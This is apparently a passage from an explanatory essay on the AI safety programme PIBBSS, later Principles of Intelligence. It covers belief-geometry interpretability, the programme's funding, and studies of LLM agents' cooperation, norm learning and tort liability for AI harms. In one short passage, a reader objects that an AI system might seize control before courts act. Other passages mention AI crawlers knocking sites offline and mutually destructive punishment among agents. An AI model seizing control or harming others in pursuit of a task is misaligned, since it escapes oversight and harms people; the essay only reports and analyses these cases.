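This work comes closer to the founders' interest in ecosystems and institutions. However, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as agents in a feedback loop, so being able to describe a system this way is no evidence that it contains agents. They also find that a coarser record of the agents' behaviour can destroy the neat separation, and records of real societies are usually coarse.

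All these networks were small and learned from artificial data. A real language model is harder to test because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there is no correct belief to compare against. Levinson (2026), with support from Simplex, attempted such a test on Google's Gemma-2-9B in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson looked for features that together traced out a triangle or tetrahedron, and picked 13 candidate groups.

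Features can form a triangle by accident if each one responds to a different kind of text. So Levinson checked whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed this test for points near the corners, in the interior, or both. None of the three comparison groups of randomly chosen features passed for either.

One group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It also scored highest in the steering test, in which Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and checked whether the model's writing changed to match. But it scored only 0.42, and one of the random groups reached 0.36. The first-, second- and third-person group also failed on interior points, which are the better test of a mixed belief. The only two groups that passed on both kinds of point did not get as far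 as the steering test, because a second language model could not reliably match texts to the descriptions of their corners. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. It gives researchers a reason to keep looking for belief geometry in language models, but the case for belief geometry still rests on toy processes.

### What the result means for the bet

This work meets Simon's test in one respect. The equations of computational mechanics describe what a good predictor must keep track of, whatever it is made of. A separate project found the same beliefs in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Prediction is only part of intelligent behaviour, but researchers have now checked a principle for that part in more than one kind of artificial system.

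Physicists arrived at the principle, though, by working out what ideal prediction requires, and Shai's group tested the consequences on networks they could train themselves. In Ammann's terms, this is idealisation followed by tinkering, with no study of intelligence-in-the-wild. The result shows that insight can transfer from physics to AI and that recruiting a neuroscientist has value, but Shai's group did not derive the prediction from anything known about brains. The PIBBSS bet would have stronger support if a structure that biologists had discovered in brains later turned up in neural networks.

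PIBBSS shares credit for the work with others. According to a forum post with the same title as the 2024 paper, Shai began the work on another grant, and Riechers spent part of the period at MATS, a separate training programme for AI safety researchers. PIBBSS's contribution included engineering help from its research manager, Lucas Teixeira, who significantly improved the experiments by the organisation's account.

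### A science strong enough for guarantees

Ammann left the directorship in 2024 to join Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government's research agency ARIA. Ammann also joined PIBBSS's newly formed board. According to PIBBSS's announcement, Teixeira took over research and Dušan Nešić continued to run operations.

In its call for the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS still described itself as making "a specific epistemic bet" on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. In a funding proposal later that year on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, PIBBSS instead emphasized speeding up the development of a science of AI mature enough to support safety guarantees. It compared AI developers to early bridge builders, who learned from collapses. Modern engineers can calculate how unlikely a bridge is to fail under a given load, and PIBBSS wanted the same kind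 of calculation for an AI system before anyone relied on it.

The proposal describes two ways to get safety guarantees. Engineers could design a system from the top down so that it can act only in ways they have specified as safe. PIBBSS chose to work from the bottom up, by understanding trained systems well enough to predict their behavior during training and in use. It thought superintelligent AI could plausibly arrive in about 3 to 15 years and took seriously the possibility of a sharp left turn, so the guarantees would have to work on the first critical try.

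PIBBSS agreed with purely theoretical groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that safety needs new concepts. Unlike them, it expected careful experiments on current models to help produce those concepts. It shared the enthusiasm for experiments found among mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network, but thought the field's standards of evidence were too low. Researchers often label a feature by what it seems to mean, and a coincidence can make a wrong label look right. PIBBSS wanted researchers to do more to rule out coincidence. The shuffled beliefs in Shai's experiment and the random groups in Levinson's are checks of this kind.

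This strategy can succeed even if the founding bet is wrong. The proposal compares AI safety to vaccine development, which needed immunology, microbiology and epidemiology. That is an argument for bringing in many disciplines, whether or not brains, markets and neural networks share any principles.

### The 2024 fellows

The 2024 fellowship reflects the change. Of the 12 projects in PIBBSS's retrospective, two clearly started from the study of natural or social systems. Aron Vallinder examined cultural evolution among language models, and Jan Bauer used ideas from computational neuroscience to study how models learn from their prompts. Projects on consciousness and on measures of emergence were more loosely connected to that kind of research.

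Much of the rest was mathematics or machine learning. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some researchers use to study how networks develop during training. Wesley Erickson studied the noise in gradient descent. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, found that the features in sparse autoencoders do not occur independently of one another, contrary to what a simple picture would suggest. Another fellow, Shaun Raviv, spent the summer preparing to write about AI safety as a journalist.

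PIBBSS reported more senior fellows, more work ready for publication and more engagement with current machine learning than in 2023. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, and one described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". This was progress after the weak 2022 results in prosaic alignment, though it was not clearly evidence for the bet.

### Kidd's case for funding, and his worry

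Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024 and explained his reasons in a comment on the Manifund proposal. He thought PIBBSS mainly supported basic research, some of it unlikely to succeed, and that this work might be critical if alignment turns out to be very hard. His examples were a sharp left turn, an intelligence explosion, or a world in which early AI systems cannot be trusted to help with alignment research. He considered the MATS portfolio, about half of which was applied work, a better overall strategy, but thought an extra dollar might do more good at PIBBSS because AI companies and MATS already covered applied research.

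Kidd also wanted more of the people he calls "Connectors", who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new research programmes. He thought training one takes 12 to 24 months, while the basic MATS programme lasts ten weeks. This is a good argument for the affiliate programme, as Shai's career illustrates, but a weaker one for the fellowship, which lasts only about three months.

In his argument about worst cases, Kidd did not discuss the possibility that an intelligence explosion might leave too little time for basic research, which takes years to mature. The research would matter most if alignment is hard and progress is slow enough for a new science to develop, or if AI systems can speed up the science safely. Kidd said that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts.

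His main reservation was that PIBBSS seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this might attract more funding but would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". He urged PIBBSS to "embrace the weird" while keeping high academic standards, and to publish how it chose applicants and research priorities.

No reply from PIBBSS appears under his comment. The closest thing to an answer is in the 2024 retrospective, where PIBBSS said it planned to "better balance" its research directions and called their diversity the programme's usual strength. That is almost an admission that the 2024 cohort had been too narrow. In its call for 2025, PIBBSS still asked for ideas from evolutionary biology and neuroscience, and added a track on cooperation among AI systems. Kidd described the drift accurately, but belief geometry was hardly mainstream when Shai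 began. PIBBSS would have had to turn away its most successful affiliate to avoid interpretability altogether.

### The organisation in 2026

Funding for the fellowship grew despite these doubts. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for it in 2023. In April 2025 it recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290, about seven times as much, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). In both grant descriptions, fellows study "the parallels between intelligent behavior in natural and artificial systems", so the funder still described the fellowship in terms of the founders' idea.

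The organisation used its old name in an announcement in autumn 2025. By early January 2026 it had become Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The new name drops the reference to biological and social systems, but the fellowship is still called the PIBBSS Fellowship.

PrincInt's newer programmes are mostly for mathematicians and physicists. From 5 January to 13 February 2026, it ran a residency in London with Iliad, a group that works on mathematical approaches to alignment. Residents received $6,000 to $15,000 to develop a research proposal that could win outside funding. The PIBBSS announcement listed 35 possible topics, including computational mechanics and renormalisation, a method physicists use to relate descriptions of a system at different scales. A few topics, such as voting and cybernetics, are closer to the founders' original interests. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral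 positions on the mathematical foundations of interpretability with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto.

The fellowship recruits much more widely. In the call for its first winter cohort, PIBBSS invited ecologists, evolutionary biologists, linguists and political theorists as well as mathematicians, and said it had more than 73 alumni. That cohort began in Cape Town in November 2026 and runs until February 2027, with places for about 20 fellows. The summer 2026 cohort worked in London from June to September and received $4,000 a month plus help with housing.

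## Tests of ideas from evolution, social norms and law, 2023 to 2026

While PIBBSS was turning towards mathematics, three fellows from 2023 and 2024 stayed much closer to the founders' idea. Each applied something from the study of human societies to AI. One used a model of how cooperation evolves, another a method for learning social norms, and the third a legal institution.

### Reputation among language-model agents

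People often help strangers who can never repay them. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which helping earns a person a good reputation and others prefer to help people with good reputations. Aron Vallinder spent the 2024 fellowship studying whether language models could develop this behaviour. His mentor was Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*.

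Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a standard test called the donor game. Agents meet in random pairs, and one agent in each pair is the donor. The donor can give up any amount of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. In the paper's sample prompt, the donor has 74 units and the recipient has 56. If the donor gives up half, the recipient gains 74 and the pair's total rises from 130 to 167, but the donor loses 37.

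No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour. The donor gains only if later partners learn what it did and reward it. Each donor therefore saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Donors need the longer record because an agent that refuses to help a stingy partner looks stingy itself to anyone who doesn't know whom it refused. In the mathematical theory of reputation, every simple norm that keeps cooperation stable allows this kind of justified punishment.

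Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds. The richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote strategies of their own and joined the next game. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times for each model.

| Model | Average resources over ten generations | Change in donations per generation, best run | Effect of letting agents punish |
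|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose, with cooperation in three of five runs | +4.35% | Somewhat richer |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little change; several runs rose and then crashed | +1.23% | Much poorer |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% | Little change |

The last column shows results when agents could spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ruined one another, while Claude agents almost never did it.

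Claude's success also depended on how a run began. In the three cooperative runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups become selfish when initial giving is below some threshold, though five runs are only weak evidence for this.

A bigger problem is that new agents rewrote the advice they received, and the new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. Donations might have grown because Claude tends to make any strategy it rewrites more generous, even if selection had little effect. The researchers acknowledged they could not rule this out.

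### Newer models and larger groups

All three models are now out of date, and later experiments had different results. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any one round but both do badly if both defect. The models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and a simulation let the higher-scoring ones spread through a population of 12. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

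OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas its GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The games differ, so this doesn't clearly show a reversal, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2024 ranking of companies' models will last. Cooperation was also fragile. When two-thirds of the population started out aggressive and some moves went wrong at random, aggression won between 52% and 77% of runs, roughly what would be expected by chance given its head start.

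The results are worse in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. One game doubles players' contributions and divides the total equally, so each unit given returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the AI assistants of users who earned more. With groups of 4, about 40% of users kept assistants instructed to act for the collective good, and welfare settled at 65% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of 64, these figures fell to 11% and 4%. The other two games also went badly in large groups.

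Willis and colleagues think group selection, a concept from evolutionary biology, probably sustained cooperation in the small groups. A group of four will sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and it then does so well that others copy its members. The agents in this study were anonymous, so they could not build reputations. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests a possible remedy by letting self-interested agents gossip publicly about one another in a version of the donor game. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this test showed that gossip in ordinary language can sustain cooperation when agents read it before deciding what to do.

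*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addressed the doubt about rewritten strategies. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different written instructions. Agents earned money for answering, and new agents with altered copies of a successful agent's instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Another charged them for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents in that market started with 1,000 units and earned 100 per answer, so one that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens per answer went bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents became terse, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

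In a third condition, the researchers removed agents at random. Accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%, which may be chance or may mean that Claude tends to write more careful instructions when asked to vary them. Selection explains why the two markets ended up so far from this baseline. Nobody rewarded wrong answers in the second market, but accuracy and length are what biologists call correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. They are linked here because a model that writes less also does less working-out.

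This line of research did transfer insight, taking a model of cultural evolution from the social sciences and later a control condition and the idea of correlated traits from biology. It has also changed how some researchers test AI, since Willis and colleagues made their simulations available as a tool for checking models before release. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) reverses the direction of study by extracting the social norm a language model applies when it judges people, then calculating how much a human population would cooperate under that norm.

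### Learning a society's rules by watching

During the 2023 fellowship, Ninell Oldenburg began studying how an AI system could learn the unwritten rules of a group it joins. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), each agent assumes that everyone around it follows the same set of rules and tries to infer them. The assumption comes from theories of human cooperation in which people think of themselves as acting together.

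Suppose an agent walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land. A purely selfish agent would take them, so an observer has some evidence of a rule against it. For each possible rule v and observed action a, the observer updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(v given a) ∝ P(a given v) × P(v).

If the observer starts 5% confident in the rule and thinks walking past is three times as likely when the rule exists, each such observation triples the odds. Six independent observations raise its confidence to about 97%. The observer estimates how likely an action is under a rule by working out what it would plan to do in the other agent's place.

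The researchers tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grew back more slowly as the river became polluted, so some agents had the job of cleaning it, and farmers had to give them apples in return. One learner considered 68 possible rules and watched three experienced agents who followed five of them. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real rules. The researchers say agents who learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps. When the experienced agents followed the rules, the group collected more apples and fewer fields dried up.

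The learner accepted far too many rules, however, and the others actually followed only 32% of them. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, while others were accidental, such as a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so the learner had never seen anyone move at that level of pollution. It also remained doubtful that farmers had to pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and the learner wrongly treated this difficulty as a lack of obligation.

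In another experiment, old agents died and were replaced by newcomers that knew no rules. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. Three agents that began without any rules came to agree on some, many of them useless. The experiments show how an agent could learn what the rules are, but they don't explain why it would obey them, because the researchers designed the agents to dislike breaking any rule they believed in, useful or not.

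This work transferred a method modelled on how people infer norms. The method worked in a world where agents could see everything and chose from a short list of possible rules, which is far from changing how companies build AI. Language models have since made a different approach more practical. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply an initial guess about a group's norms, which an agent could then correct by observation.

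### Making companies pay for catastrophes in advance

Gabriel Weil, whose research was mainly on climate law according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), was also a 2023 fellow. He proposed using tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, to make AI companies more careful. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law article, he argues that people can often trace harm from an AI system to whoever trained or deployed it, whereas with climate change it is very hard to trace a flood to one company's emissions.

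Two gaps in American law weaken this incentive. Victims usually have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care, and the law does not count declining to build the system as a reasonable precaution. Weil's proposed remedy is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite.

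The other gap is harder to fill because most of the expected harm comes from disasters that would be too large for the company to pay for, or would leave no courts to make it pay. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to "pull forward" this liability through punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. A court would add them when a smaller accident showed that the company had also risked a catastrophe.

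In simplified form, let p be the chance of a smaller accident, q the chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, and H the cost of the catastrophe. If a court adds qH/p to the bill after each smaller accident, the company expects to pay

p × (qH/p) = qH,

which is the full expected cost of the catastrophe. With p at 1 in 100, q at 1 in 100,000 and H at $1 trillion, the court would add $1 billion and the company's expected payment would be $10 million. Weil would also require insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that a cautious insurer has to approve the risk.

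A reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* objected that Weil's liability scheme only discourages small incidents, and that an AI system might seize control before a court could rule on one. Weil largely agreed, replying that the scheme would work poorly if catastrophes come without smaller warning accidents, or if company leaders expect them to. He also saw that companies might prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, so he would award punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the accident would also reduce the larger risk. This deals with the second problem, if courts can judge which precautions do both, but not with the first. Compulsory insurance helps somewhat with the first because companies must persuade an insurer to cover them before anything goes wrong.

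Some scholars want tort law only as a stopgap until regulators take over. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. A talk announcement from Harvard College (2026) describes Weil as regularly consulting with legislators, and he still presents the same three elements of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not happen, so that part of the proposal, which is the boldest, probably needs new legislation.

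Weil applied an existing institution, tort law, to AI. This could affect how people govern AI even if no one shows that AI systems resemble natural ones, because tort law would act on companies, which already respond to the threat of lawsuits. His work is a strong example of what a scholar from another field can contribute, but it gives the PIBBSS bet almost no support.

### Shared principles or imitation

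Vallinder's project and the experiments that followed it are more relevant to the bet. But language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about game theory and fairness, so if a group of them cooperates as people do, they may be imitating what people wrote rather than sharing a deeper principle with people.

Vallinder and Hughes nearly make this objection when they warn that some games may be over-represented in a model's training data. They also cite a study in which language models that passed on stories favoured social and negative information, as people do. A model could easily pick up that bias from human writing, and there is no obvious reason why every intelligent system would have it.

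Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the objection, that a model merely recognises a famous game. In one set of prompts, Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. From an equal start, cooperation still won most often for all four models. This doesn't rule out broader versions of the objection, because the models were also trained on text about trade negotiations.

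The market experiment is better evidence of a shared principle. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' study did not know they were competing, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have acted out a story about competition, yet selection still changed the population. But the principle is very general, because it applies to anything that varies, makes copies and survives at different rates. A language model wrote all the new instructions, and accuracy and length were linked even without selection.

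Both explanations are probably partly right, although none of these researchers draws this conclusion. Selection works on AI agents much as it does on organisms and customs, but the strategies it selects from come largely from training. A cleaner test would use agents that have never learned from human text. *The Reciprocity Gradient* distinguishes whether gossip can coordinate already capable agents from whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation "from gradients alone". If agents that had never learned from human text independently arrived at justified punishment, the PIBBSS bet would have much stronger support.

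Imitation would still make social science useful for predicting how today's language models behave, as long as they stay close to human behaviour. But it gives no reason to expect social science to help predict future systems that learn mostly in other ways, which are the systems the founders set out to understand.

### Studying groups of AI agents directly

The founders turned to nature partly because there was no advanced AI to study (the problem of epistemic access). Researchers can now observe hundreds of capable agents in one simulation, as well as some effects outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers that competed so aggressively for training data that they knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

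In discussing evolution, Peralice argued that even poor direct evidence is better than an analogy. That argument applies here too, and PIBBSS had already accepted part of it in 2024 by embracing experiments on current models.

On the other side, Pilgrim and colleagues argue that researchers can't easily understand a population by studying its members one at a time. They experiment on populations of AI agents much as microbiologists experiment on evolving bacteria. Direct findings can also go out of date quickly, as the changed position of OpenAI's models suggests. The explanation for why large groups find it hard to cooperate should hold for longer, because it depends on how the game divides rewards rather than which model is playing.

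It follows, though these researchers do not say so, that limited epistemic access to AI is now a weaker reason to study ants or markets instead. Access remains a problem for systems more capable than any that exist. Biology and social science have a more modest use in helping people design experiments on AI and interpret the results.

It is too early to say whether recent fellows are using natural systems in this way. In their calls for applicants, PIBBSS (for 2025) and Principles of Intelligence (for summer 2026) describe the fields they want applicants from but do not list projects. In the call for the winter cohort, PIBBSS says applicants need no project in mind, because it helps them develop one during the interviews. That cohort will present its work at a symposium when the fellowship ends in February 2027.
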